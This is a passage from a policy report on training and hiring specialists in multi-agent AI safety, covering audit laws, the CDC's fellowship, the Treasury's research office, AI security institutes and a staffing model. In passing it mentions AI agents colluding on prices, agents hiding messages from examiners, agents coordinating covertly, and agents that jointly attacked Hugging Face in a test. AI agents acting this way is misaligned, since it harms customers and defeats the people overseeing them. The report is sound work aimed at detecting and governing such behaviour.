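| Check that the test copies the details of the real deployment that affect behaviour | Knowledge of how companies connect models to prices, tools and other agents | Skill in interviewing engineers and reading their code |

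An entry like this also suggests how to test candidates. An examiner could give them the records of three simulated markets. In the first, the agents collude. In the second, they never learned to compete, and in the third, they charge so much that customers have left. A candidate who can tell the three apart and explain how understands the third task. The fourth task is much harder to examine, because when a candidate finds no hidden messages, both the candidate and the examiner may have missed them.

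Adding about ten statements on interacting agents to the AI security section of the NICE framework would be quicker than creating a new role, which may not be necessary. NICE, the government programme that runs the framework, recently updated that section, and its programme office invites proposals. Drafting the statements might take a few specialists a week or two.

The counts of statements show how detailed the framework is, but not whether employers who use it hire better people, and good evidence on that is hard to find. A shared description can at least stop a university and an employer from using "multi-agent testing" for different jobs.

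### Designated universities

Universities need a reason to teach what the framework describes, and the prospect of funding gives them one even without a legal requirement. In 1999 the National Security Agency began to designate universities as centres of academic excellence if their courses met its requirements. Seven had qualified by May 1999, according to CAE Community's *The National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity (NCAE-C) Program's History*. More than 400 institutions now hold a designation, which allows them to compete for certain grants and apply to take part in the CyberCorps scholarships.

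CSET tried to find out whether the 365 designated institutions it counted produce cybersecurity graduates at a higher rate than others, looking at certificates, associate's degrees and bachelor's degrees. Even a clear difference would not show that designation had caused it, because a university with a large cybersecurity department has more reason to apply. A better test would follow the same universities before and after designation and compare them with others that applied at about the same time and failed. CSET's measure would also be of little use for multi-agent safety, which needs many people with doctorates.

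Universities can now earn a joint designation in AI and cybersecurity, but only if they are already designated in cyber defence or cyber operations, according to CAE Community. A university with excellent game theorists and no such designation would have to build a cybersecurity programme first. A separate designation for multi-agent safety could start with seven universities, as the original designation did, which would be reasonable for a field whose main taxonomy has authors from eighteen. It should require at least one professor who can supervise the subject, since it is easier to list courses than to find someone to teach them.

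### AI audit laws

Illinois has come closest to creating a legal demand for people who can test advanced AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies to large developers of frontier models. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies that qualify later have 90 days before this requirement applies. California's and New York's frontier model laws only require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois Act as part of a wider shift from asking companies to document their safety measures to making them prove that the measures work.

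The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards exist for company accounts, but there are hardly any yet for groups of AI agents, so an auditor could satisfy the requirement with a team that knows single-agent safety well and has never tested two agents together.

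What an audit covers matters even more than the auditor's qualifications. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a developer's safety framework must address catastrophic-risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The list does not include interactions among agents. These could still come up under catastrophic risk or internal use, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together during a test. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework has little reason to look for a danger that the framework omits.

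In California, by contrast, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, none of which is a standard of technical competence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* describes rules that protect whistleblowers at audit firms and allow the state to remove a firm from the registry, but does not mention interacting agents. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill set minimum standards for audits under other state laws. A registry of this kind sets rules for auditors but relies on other laws to create demand for their work.

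The Illinois Act is likely to create few jobs at first. If ten companies fall under it and each audit uses one multi-agent specialist for three months, the audits would require 2.5 full-time equivalents a year, or about a tenth of the field's present core. The nuclear rule creates far more work because it covers people who run and maintain a plant every day, while the Illinois audit is annual. A rule modeled more closely on the nuclear one would require AI developers, and perhaps companies that let agents trade or set prices, to train their own staff to test and supervise groups of agents.

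Even 2.5 posts would be hard to fill. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law. Many multi-agent researchers work for AI companies, and others have grants from them, so some of the best-qualified people might be unable to audit the companies they know. Those who remain eligible also supervise students. Audit firms had about 15 months to prepare when California's governor signed the registry bill, much less than Southern Nuclear gave its instructors. They will have to retrain people who already test language models, since nobody who starts a doctorate now will finish in time.

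### Standards written too early

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, its witness argued that there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a registry without them would lead to uneven audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI auditing to the auditing of company accounts and said business could not function without the latter. The comparison explains why people want auditors, but it doesn't address the Chamber's objection, because accountants agree far more than AI auditors do on what to check.

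Writing the standards first is also risky, because methods in multi-agent safety are changing quickly and a required curriculum could keep people learning the old ones. For example, a course based on the best pricing research of 2020 would have prepared students to test simple learning programs, but not the language models that researchers were testing in 2024.

A bad standard can also make a dangerous system look safe. If the law required auditors to inspect only the model and its prompt, they could approve a pricing system whose problem lay in its connection to the market, and the company could then use the approval in its defence.

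The nuclear rule and the NICE framework both offer a way around this. The NRC's commissioners rejected the prescriptive draft and regulated the process of training instead of its content. During the consultation, some commenters still feared that companies would treat the process as a "cookbook". The NRC shared this concern and replied that companies could teach more than the analysis called for. Part 53, a newer set of federal reactor rules, still requires this process, but for three broad groups of staff instead of the 1993 rule's nine narrower ones.

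NIST keeps its list of cybersecurity roles separate from the main NICE Framework publication so that it can change the list more easily. *NICE Framework Components v2.0.0* (March 2025) removed two whole categories and added a role for the security of industrial equipment. NIST added a role for supplier risks 13 months later. Employers may keep using an old edition, so frequent revision does not guarantee that anyone teaches the new material. Tying an audit licence to the current edition would solve that problem, but auditors would then have to follow any mistakes in it.

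For multi-agent testing, it makes sense to agree now on a few tasks and the evidence an auditor should provide, but to leave the methods open. For example, an auditor might have to compare a team of agents with a single agent, without having to use a particular benchmark. The tasks in the illustration above are defined clearly enough to support that kind of requirement, but not a compulsory degree or a licence to practise. A compulsory annual review would suit the subject better than a detailed rule that a legislature has to amend.

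Reviewing training also requires records of what has gone wrong. The NRC reads plants' reports of mishaps for signs that training has failed, and it can inspect a training programme when staff start to make more mistakes. Multi-agent safety has few public incidents. The Illinois Act may help, because it also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. If officials recorded whether each incident involved more than one agent, and whether earlier tests had missed the problem, course designers would have some basis for deciding what to teach next.

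## Public bodies that train or hire their own specialists

An audit is of little use to a government if nobody on its staff can judge it. If other places follow Illinois, public bodies will need to employ a few people who understand how AI agents interact. American public health agencies have trained their own disease investigators since 1951. The US Treasury has instead tried since 2010 to hire existing experts on financial crises, and several governments are now hiring AI researchers in much the same way.

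### Two years of supervised outbreaks

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) is a two-year fellowship at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency. It is meant to supply federal, state and local government with epidemiologists, who study how diseases spread. According to *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, the EIS began by training physicians and later admitted scientists with doctorates, nurses, veterinarians and some other health workers.

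New officers first take a course of about four weeks on disease surveillance, outbreak investigation, communication and emergency response. They spend the other 23 months or so of the fellowship on real outbreaks and health problems, working under experienced epidemiologists at the CDC or in a state or local health department.

The supervision matters because a beginner's mistake can look like a discovery. Suppose 20 guests fall ill after a wedding and 18 of them ate the chicken. A new officer might blame the chicken without checking the 40 guests who stayed well. If 36 of them also ate it, the share is 90 per cent in both groups and the chicken is probably not the cause. A good supervisor would ask what the healthy guests ate before anyone shut down the caterer. Someone who calls a price collusive without working out the competitive price makes a similar mistake.

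EIS officers usually arrive with one profession and learn a second, as an economist or engineer who retrained for multi-agent safety would.

Many EIS officers later run public health agencies. *A scoping review on how field epidemiology training programs are addressing regional and global health priorities* reports that four of the CDC's 12 directors between 1953 and 2016 were EIS graduates and led the agency for almost 25 years in total. Graduates also made up 58 per cent of the 50 people who directed the CDC's centres between 2000 and 2016. These figures show that the EIS is a common route to senior posts, but not what share of officers reach them or stay in public health. Some graduates would surely have reached those posts without the EIS.

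### Why graduates abroad stay in government

Other countries have set up similar schemes, called field epidemiology training programmes, which have better figures on retention. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs*, from 2017, estimates that about 80 per cent of recent graduates still work for their national health ministry or its equivalent. Counts from single countries are similar. In Ghana, 80 to 90 per cent of 192 graduates still work in the ministries of health, agriculture and environment, according to *Needs assessment of the advanced Ghana field epidemiology and laboratory training program*. In South Africa, 24 of the first 30 had public health jobs by 2011, according to *Public health systems strengthening in Africa*.

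Retention rates depend on what counts as staying. Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues (2010), in *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, counted graduates who stayed and worked in their home country, including those who left government. *Strengthening national, regional and global health capacity* reports a survey of 53 people who had held a World Health Organization fellowship in the Western Pacific after their national training. Of these, 87 per cent were based in the country where they had trained, but only 72 per cent worked for a national or local health department.

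That survey also suggests one reason why retention is so high. Of the 53 former fellows, 34 had the same employer in 2018 as when they joined the fellowship. Many of them had kept a government job they already held, so the programme was not the only reason they stayed. Training existing staff is still sensible, because a health ministry that trains its own employee does not have to find that person a post afterwards. Finding posts for graduates was the weak point of the American cybersecurity scholarships.

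Some countries have also created posts for graduates, such as provincial epidemiologist, or required the training for existing posts. Employers seem to value the field work more than the degree that sometimes comes with it. All 30 South African trainees completed the field programme, but only 19 had received their university degree by 2011. Since 24 had public health jobs, at least five were employed without the degree.

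Graduates then teach the next group. In most countries they direct the programme and supervise trainees in the field, and some move abroad to help start new programmes. Three of the 30 South Africans joined the staff of their own programme. If one in ten graduates became a full-time supervisor and each supervised four trainees at a time, a programme could grow without taking supervisors from anyone else. Having graduates supervise may be the most useful part of the model for multi-agent safety, because the field has so few supervisors.

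A competition authority could send one of its economists to work for two years at a laboratory that tests pricing agents, and keep the economist's job open. The laboratory would gain an economist for that time, and the authority would get back someone who could judge a company's evidence. Meanwhile the authority would be short one member of staff, which would be hard for a small agency.

### The cuts of 2025

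The US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, lost 19.2 per cent of its staff in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026). That figure covers the whole department and does not show how many EIS officers lost their posts.

Recent recruits were especially vulnerable. Across the federal government, the number of people with less than two years' service fell by 43 per cent, from about 375,000 to 214,000, while the workforce as a whole shrank by about a tenth. Their share of the workforce fell from 16.2 per cent to 10.3 per cent. Part of the drop reflects a sharp fall in hiring, but most people in this group were also still on probation and lacked full civil service protection. An EIS posting lasts two years, so officers who come from outside government spend the whole posting in this group.

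Cancelling one intake of trainees does harm for longer than a year. A programme that takes ten people a year for two years each will be half its usual size the following year. Ten years later, there will be ten fewer candidates for senior posts and fewer supervisors for new trainees.

### An office for risks between firms

The Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the US Treasury, may be the closest any government has come to having an institute for multi-agent risk. According to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*, Congress created it in 2010 because senior policymakers discovered during the financial crisis that they lacked information, particularly about firms outside traditional banking. The OFR supports a council of financial regulators, each of which mainly watches its own part of the system.

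The repo market shows why someone has to look at the whole market. An investment fund might borrow cash overnight, with government bonds as security, and renew the loan every day. If its lender refuses to renew, the fund has to sell the bonds, which lowers their price. That reduces the value of the bonds other funds hold, so their lenders may also refuse, and the refusals together can cause a crash. An inspector who visited only one of the lenders would find nothing wrong, because each acted prudently.

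Collecting data on repo lending has probably been the most useful work of the Office of Financial Research (OFR). Its latest collection made over $5 trillion of this lending visible to regulators, on top of the $7 trillion they could already see, according to the OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. The OFR has also worked on theory, and one of its first three working papers, in 2012, was about agent-based models (Kutler, 2026, *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*). These models simulate many banks or traders that react to one another, but the simulated traders were not AI agents in the modern sense.

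### Half the researchers it wanted

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) planned to employ 275 to 300 people by 2014 or 2015. Its *2012 Annual Report to Congress on Human Capital Planning* (2012) called competition for specialists a key challenge, because universities, companies and other public bodies often paid considerably more.

Congress had tried to prevent this with a law that let the OFR set salaries outside the standard federal pay scale and required it to aim for pay comparable to that of certain financial regulators. The OFR based its pay system on that of the agency that supervises national banks. Even so, Carrier Management (2013) reported that the OFR's pay scale was lower than those of some other agencies.

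The Office of Financial Research had more trouble finding specialists than other staff. By June 2013 it had filled 54 of 76 posts in management and support (71 per cent), but only 30 of 61 in its research centre (49 per cent), according to its *2013 Annual Report to Congress on Human Capital Planning* (2013). About 6 per cent of its staff were on loan from other organisations. It also planned fellowships of up to two years for academics and professionals, who would do research and teach the permanent staff.

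Slow senior appointments probably also made recruiting harder, since an economist with other offers might well hesitate to join a research office without knowing who would choose its research. In September 2012 the OFR had no director and no deputy director for research. The president had nominated Richard Berner, a former Morgan Stanley economist, as director in December 2011, but the Senate did not confirm him until January 2013.

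The OFR then had trouble proving its worth. Other regulators were reluctant to share data with it, and the industry harshly criticized its first formal study, on the risks posed by asset managers. In January 2015 GAO began an outside review of how useful the office was to regulators and Congress. Its staff faced long delays in getting access to officials and information, and GAO eventually ended the review without publishing a report, partly because the Treasury's inspector general was already investigating whistleblowers' allegations.

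### Cut, rebuilt and cut again

In 2017 the OFR faced proposals to cut its budget by 25 per cent and its staff of 207 by 45 per cent, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog's Criticisms Add to Woes of Agency Already at Risk of Elimination* (2017). Within two years its staff had fallen to about 100. By the time its director told Congress that it was hiring again, it had published two working papers in 2019 (Morning Consult's *Office of Financial Research Picks Up Hiring After Trump Cuts, Director Says*). The table combines the office's own figures with those of Morning Consult and Kutler.

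| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | 30 |
| September 2012 | 120 |
| September 2013 | 180 |
| 2017 | Nearly 220 |
| 2019 | About 100 |
| January 2025 | 205 |
| September 2025 | 109 |
| Fiscal years 2026 and 2027 | 72 (planned) |

After the first cuts, the OFR doubled in size over more than five years, then lost nearly all of that growth in eight months. About 30 per cent of its staff accepted the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation, and others left through normal attrition.

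In March 2026 the Treasury sent notice of further layoffs, to take effect by mid-May, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). It planned to keep 70 employees of the office and two Treasury lawyers. The office's research centre would shrink from 40 full-time equivalents to 24. The 2027 budget sets aside $16.7 million for salaries and $16.8 million for outside advisory and assistance services. The office has also closed a shared computing system that it launched in 2023 for regulators to analyse data together.

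None of this reduces the government's deficit, because large financial firms pay for the OFR through fees. Republican critics in Congress say the OFR duplicates other agencies' work. Its defenders, including two former Federal Reserve chairs, say its data help regulators see risks they would otherwise miss. Bair and Goodman (2025), in *A Government Agency Worth Saving*, concede that the OFR has not lived up to its original purpose but would restructure it and keep its data available.

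The OFR's own performance measures do little to settle the argument. It met every deadline for requests from the regulators' council from 2021 to 2025, even though it lost 47 per cent of its workforce in 2025. Meeting deadlines is therefore probably a poor measure of the quality of its work. An AI institute that counted only the reports it delivered on time could have the same problem. It would do better to record whether regulators or companies changed anything because of its findings.

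### The AI security institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Like the OFR, it has mostly looked for people who are already experts. Its chief scientist and its research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. The institute was still advertising posts in August 2026, including *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

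Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The civil service reaches that figure by adding an allowance to an ordinary salary. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of a 2025 advertisement, lists a top-level salary of £68,770 and a technical talent allowance of £76,230, which more than doubles the pay.

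That is about three times what Oxford offered its multi-agent postdocs, so the institute can compete with universities, but it cannot match the companies. Anthropic's lowest advertised salary for a senior multi-agent researcher, $500,000, is more than two and a half times the institute's highest ordinary pay. The Star calls recruiting a challenge but also reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages. A government can fill some posts with people willing to give up that much money, but it would be risky to assume that enough of them have the particular skills it wants.

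Security rules further reduce the number of eligible candidates. Applicants for the advertised research post needed a clearance that normally requires two years' residence in Britain, and they had to be willing to undergo deeper vetting.

Brigit Goebelbecker, a former member of the institute's staff, is the Cooperative AI Foundation's new chief executive, so people who leave the institute may still work in the field.

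The institute has no regulatory power, and AI companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. The OFR, by contrast, can demand data from any American financial company, and it used the promise of unique data to attract recruits. Such access matters even more for multi-agent risk than for ordinary model testing, because no single company has the full record of how its agents interact with others.

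The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models and has legal power to request information from companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, works with companies mainly by agreement. The Department of Commerce lost 13.8 per cent of its staff in 2025, according to Pew Research Center, though the centre's own loss could have been larger or smaller.

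Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised at least one job on the risks of AI agents, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, with a closing date in March 2026. The job title could cover interacting agents or only agents that work alone. Singapore's institute has published on the stability of groups of agents, and in August 2026 Australia's published a much more detailed study of how to manage such groups.

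### Australia's multi-agent framework

Five researchers at the Gradient Institute, an independent research organisation, wrote the Australian study for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of AI agents by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the same rules. In open environments, agents meet with no central authority.

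The table gives an example of each. The last column is not part of the framework. It suggests what a government specialist could contribute.

| Governance | Example | Who can reduce the risk | Work for a public specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | An insurer's agents process its own claims | The insurer | Check whether the insurer tested the agents together |
| Federated | Several companies' agents trade in one marketplace | The companies and whoever sets the marketplace's rules | Compare records across companies and look for collusion |
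| Open | Agents deal with strangers' agents on the internet | Companies acting together, through shared standards and infrastructure | Help design ways to identify agents and report incidents |

An individual company can do less and less about the risks from the first row to the last. The insurer can switch off its whole system, while a company in the marketplace can switch off only its own agent. The case for public specialists is therefore strongest for federated and open systems, for much the same reason that Congress wanted an office to look across financial firms.

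Reid and colleagues examine four management tasks that become harder when agents interact:

- **Attribution** means working out which agent, and which person or company behind it, caused an outcome. Sometimes no single agent did.
- **Authorisation** means making sure that each agent has permission for what it does. An agent that creates other agents should pass on only part of its own authority.
- **Oversight** means that responsible people can follow what the agents do and step in. More agents produce more messages, and faster than people can read them.
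- **Evaluation** means checking that the system is fit for its purpose before and during its use, including how the agents behave together.

Companies already stop one employee from both requesting and approving a payment, and they can apply the same rule to agents. Other remedies have no good precedent, because human employees rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. A company can run thousands of copies of one agent, so a single flaw may appear in all of them at once.

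The framework also bears on how quickly governments need to hire. Reid and colleagues consulted people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations in mid-2026 seldom connected agents to one another on purpose. Coding tools that divide a job among several agents were an exception. Most agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks and strict limits. The sample was small, the market changes quickly, and consumers had already begun to send their own agents to companies' customer services. Still, the findings suggest that a government starting a two-year training programme now might have graduates before connected agents become common in ordinary business, though they could also arrive too late.

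Reid and colleagues' framework would be a good basis for training a government tester because it lists possible safeguards for each failure and identifies who could apply them. It does not recommend policies or prescribe particular safeguards. A trainee could take a real system, decide which kind of governance it has, and find a failure that nobody involved has the power to stop.

However, the project has a weakness as a way to build public expertise. The department paid for the study, but the people who gained experience by writing it work for the Gradient Institute. The department also does not guarantee the study's accuracy. Commissioning outsiders is reasonable for a small public institute, since it is quick and brings in people who might refuse a government job. But someone inside the department still has to choose the contractor, notice weak arguments and apply the framework to new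 cases. Seconding one or two officials to the project would have given the government some of that experience at little extra cost.

### What makes expertise last

Higher pay mainly helps with recruitment. The British allowance makes it possible to hire researchers who could never afford to live in London on a postdoc's salary, and a government that wants senior people will need something similar. But the OFR also offered special pay, and it filled only half its research posts in its first three years. Better salaries also could not have saved the posts that the Treasury meant to abolish when the government decided to shrink.

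Supervised practice has the strongest record, because it produces replacements for the people who leave and, eventually, new supervisors. However, much of the evidence comes from the programmes themselves, and many trainees already worked for the government that kept them. For a small field, training existing staff may be an advantage, since it is easier to retrain a regulator's economist than to recruit someone from outside.

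The Treasury was able to cut the OFR's staff even though the office had a stable budget, which came from fees on financial firms and did not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. For an AI institute, the source of the money may therefore matter less than who decides how many people it employs. Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill in January 2026 that would address this directly by setting minimum budgets and staffing levels for the OFR and the regulators' council. A legal minimum could also protect an office that does poor work, so it should come with a regular outside review that the office cannot obstruct.

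The OFR's independence was similarly incomplete. By law, its director can testify to Congress without showing the testimony to anyone first. But the director reports to the Treasury secretary and must consult the secretary on the office's budget and staff size. The freedom to testify is less useful when the people whom the office might embarrass can decide how large it is. The last Senate-confirmed director left in 2022.

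Publishing more would give an AI institute some protection, because outsiders can defend only work they have seen. Britain's institute keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain agencies and companies. Some secrecy is necessary when a finding would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify for general methods of testing groups of agents, which universities could also use for teaching. But publication doesn't guarantee protection. The OFR's data were public and had distinguished supporters, but the office still lost nearly half its staff in a year.

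Spreading specialists across several offices is also safer. EIS graduates work in state health departments as well as the CDC, so federal job cuts cannot remove all of them. The OFR's researchers worked in a single small office, which shrank about twice as fast as the Treasury did in 2025. A government could place its multi-agent specialists in a competition authority, a financial regulator and an AI security institute, and train them together. Each body would need at least two or three, because a specialist who works alone has no colleague nearby to consult.

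## A worked plan for doubling the number of researchers

Suppose governments and charities wanted to double, within five years, the number of people who study multi-agent AI risk. Nobody seems to have published a staffing model for AI safety, but health planners have long used simple ones. They start with the number of people in a profession, then each year subtract those who leave and add those who join, an approach that *A model linking clinical workforce skill mix planning to health* calls "essentially a numbers game". The same arithmetic works for a research field, although most of the values have to be assumptions.

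### The staffing equation

Next year's researchers = this year's researchers × (1 − yearly loss) + mentors × trainees per mentor × share who stay

The first part of the equation is the number of current researchers who will still be in the field in a year, and the second is the number of newcomers. A trainee counts as staying if they take a research post in the field after training, and the yearly loss applies to them only from then on.

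The example uses these assumptions:

- 150 researchers at the start
- 30 mentors
- 2 trainees per mentor each year
- 60 per cent of trainees stay
- 8 per cent of researchers leave each year

The figure of 150 is a headcount that includes many people who would spend only part of their time on the subject, so it is much larger than the field's core of 20–25 full-time equivalents. The share of trainees who stay in multi-agent work is set at 60 per cent, below the 80 per cent MATS reports for AI safety, because a trainee can stay in AI safety but leave multi-agent work. A yearly loss of 8 per cent means that people stay for 12.5 years on average, which is optimistic for a field where many posts last two years.

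In the first year 12 people leave and 36 join, which brings the total to 174. After five years it reaches about 252, well short of double.

About 99 of the original 150 researchers would remain after five years, so reaching 300 would require 201 newcomers still in the field by then. Some newcomers also leave, so adding one person a year for five years yields a gain of about 4.26 people. The field would therefore need to add about 47 people a year (201 divided by 4.26). If 60 per cent of trainees stay, that requires 79 trainees a year and, at two trainees per mentor, 40 mentors.

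| End of year | 30 mentors | 40 mentors | 30 mentors for two years, then 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 186 | 174 |
| 2 | 196 | 219 | 196 |
| 3 | 216 | 250 | 228 |
| 4 | 235 | 278 | 258 |
| 5 | 252 | 303 | 285 |

The last column is the most realistic because the ten extra mentors do not exist yet. If finding them takes two years, the field doubles in the sixth year instead of the fifth.

The proportions are the same for a field of any size. About 13 trainees and 7 mentors a year would be enough to grow a core of 25 full-time equivalents to 50.

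### Which value matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Worse value | Researchers after five years | Better value | Researchers after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 20 | 201 | 40 | 303 |
| Trainees per mentor | 1 | 176 | 3 | 329 |
| Share who stay | 40% | 201 | 80% | 303 |
| Yearly loss | 12% | 221 | 4% | 288 |

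The number of new researchers is the number of mentors multiplied by the trainees per mentor and the share of trainees who stay. Raising any of these by a third has the same effect, but some are easier to change than others. Giving each mentor a third trainee would probably reduce the quality of supervision unless research managers took over some of the work, though it looks like the easiest change. An extra mentor adds 1.2 researchers a year, or about five by the end of the plan, so it makes sense to recruit people who can supervise others before recruiting beginners.

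The share who stay can be hard to raise, as Gibbs, Basson and colleagues (2016) found in their study of American medical schools, *Decoupling of the minority PhD talent pool and assistant professor hiring*. Universities awarded 5,842 biomedical doctorates to scientists from underrepresented minorities between 2005 and 2013, yet the schools' basic science departments had six fewer assistant professors from those groups in 2014 than in 2005. In simulations, awarding more doctorates barely changed these groups' share of the posts, even by 2080. Their share rose when more of those who already had doctorates entered the job market and were hired.

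The share of researchers who leave each year matters more after the first five years than during them. A field of 300 people that loses 8 per cent a year must replace 24 of them annually, which takes 40 trainees and 20 mentors.

### Two limits on growth

The equation leaves out the number of jobs. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) presents a model of American professors in which the openings each year equal the posts that people leave plus any new ones. The same constraint would limit growth in multi-agent safety. If employers refill every vacancy and add 15 posts a year, the field will have 225 people after five years, however many it trains. With 40 mentors, 48 newcomers would want posts in the first year, but only 27 posts would be open (12 from departures and 15 new), so 21 people would have to leave.

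In Gibbs and colleagues' model, fewer people leave because unsuccessful candidates can wait for a post. When no more than a fifth of candidates find a post, one in five of them gives up that year. People who can run experiments on language models have well-paid alternatives, so it is safer to assume that those who don't find a post leave immediately.

If the number of jobs is limited, better retention also does not make the field grow. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu estimated that later retirement reduced the hiring of new professors by about 20 per cent. Similarly, if the number of multi-agent posts is fixed at 150, halving the yearly loss from 8 to 4 per cent cuts openings from 12 to 6 a year. Better retention still keeps more experienced people in the field and saves on training.

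Universities alone could not employ everyone. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) multiplies the yearly number of new engineering doctorates per professor by a 20-year career, which gives about eight. If the number of posts stays the same, only one graduate in eight can become a professor. The figure for computer science is similar. A mentor who trained two people a year for 20 years would train 40, and only one could inherit the mentor's post. Most of the others would need jobs at companies, nonprofits or public bodies.

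The other limit is time. Doctoral applications for autumn 2027 close this winter, so money agreed next spring would mostly pay for students who start in autumn 2028. If their doctorates take five years, they will finish in 2033, a year after the end of a plan that begins in autumn 2027. A few students on shorter British doctorates might finish in time, but the plan should not count on them.

The doctorates are still worth funding because a larger field would need 24 replacements each year, and because some problems take longer to study than a short course allows. For example, one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 doctoral fellows will study the circuits inside AI agents that let them coordinate covertly. Ten new doctoral students a year would eventually supply six of the 24 annual replacements, if 60 per cent of the students stayed in the field.

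### Converting economists and security researchers

Doctorates take too long, so nearly all the growth has to come from people who already have most of the skills. The plan would therefore include a 12-week conversion course for 80 people a year, half of them economists or game theorists and half security researchers.

For the first four weeks, the economists would learn to run language-model agents in large numbers, while the security researchers would learn repeated games and how to compute a competitive price. Each economist would then work with a security researcher on a six-week project. One pair might build a market in which pricing agents can leave each other notes. The economist would test whether the agents punish price cuts, and the security researcher would search the notes for hidden messages. In the last two weeks, each pair would look for an error that the teachers had planted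 in a finished study. MATS fellows usually complete a research plan and a poster in twelve weeks too, so the schedule is tight but possible.

Existing programmes do parts of this. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that Anthropic now recruits separately for five tracks, including one for AI security and one for economics, society and policy. MATS encourages applications from policy professionals with a background in cybersecurity.

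Eye care, another small profession, offers a precedent for training newcomers alongside experienced workers. *Narrowing the gap between eye care needs and service provision* proposes a training scheme in which existing workers who have improved their skills join school leavers in the first stage. After a year, graduates can start work or go on to the next stage. A conversion course could work the same way, with some economists returning to a competition authority and others going on to a doctorate or a research post. Health planners also count trained people who return to the profession. Multi-agent safety could try to win back people who left the field after a doctorate in multi-agent learning, who might need only half the course.

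The best evidence against this part of the plan comes from medical research, where changing scientists' direction is very expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside about $2–3 million in total for projects on a narrow topic. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more and moved their work towards the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. He estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change the direction of their work by 30 per cent.

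The plan relies on 48 converts a year, or 240 in all, who would cost $960 million at $4 million each. That estimate is probably far too high for this field. The $4 million is mostly a research budget, and a pricing experiment can cost less than $100 to run. Biomedical scientists also have laboratories and long specialist training that tie them to their subject. The course, moreover, would attract people who already want to switch. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) suggests that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

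Attrition is a bigger worry, because an economist who converts can return to studying auctions when the grant ends. If 20 per cent of newcomers left each year, compared with 8 per cent of everyone else, the plan with 40 mentors would end with about 260 researchers instead of 303. Long-term posts are the obvious remedy. Myers also points out that hardly any research funders pay scientists simply to change subject. A conversion course would do that, so its funders should record where graduates are working after one year and again after five.

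### What the plan would cost

The estimate below uses published figures where they exist and exchanges pounds at about $1.35. It assumes 40 mentors from the start.

| Item | Low unit cost | High unit cost | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 course places | $20,500 | $127,000 | $8.2m–$50.8m |
| 40 mentors for one day a week | $39,000 a year | $100,000 a year | $7.8m–$20.0m |
| 3 research managers | Included in course places | $195,000 a year | $0–$2.9m |
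| 50 doctorates | $135,000 | $310,000 | $6.8m–$15.5m |
| 333 years of work in new posts | $135,000 a year | $292,500 a year | $45.0m–$97.4m |
| **Total** | | | **$67.8m–$186.6m** |

The low figure for course places is the cost of the Cape Town fellowship, and the high figure is the cost of pay and computing on Anthropic's four-month fellowship. An economist who earns $150,000 a year would lose $37,500 by taking three months of unpaid leave, so Cape Town's stipend of about $9,400 would mainly suit people whose employers keep paying them. Stipends are also rising quickly. MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 and will pay $6,400 in winter 2027.

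Each mentor would spend half a day a week on each of two trainees, which is a fifth of a working week. The low estimate of the cost of a mentor's time is a fifth of the top ordinary salary at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the high estimate is a fifth of the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for a senior multi-agent researcher.

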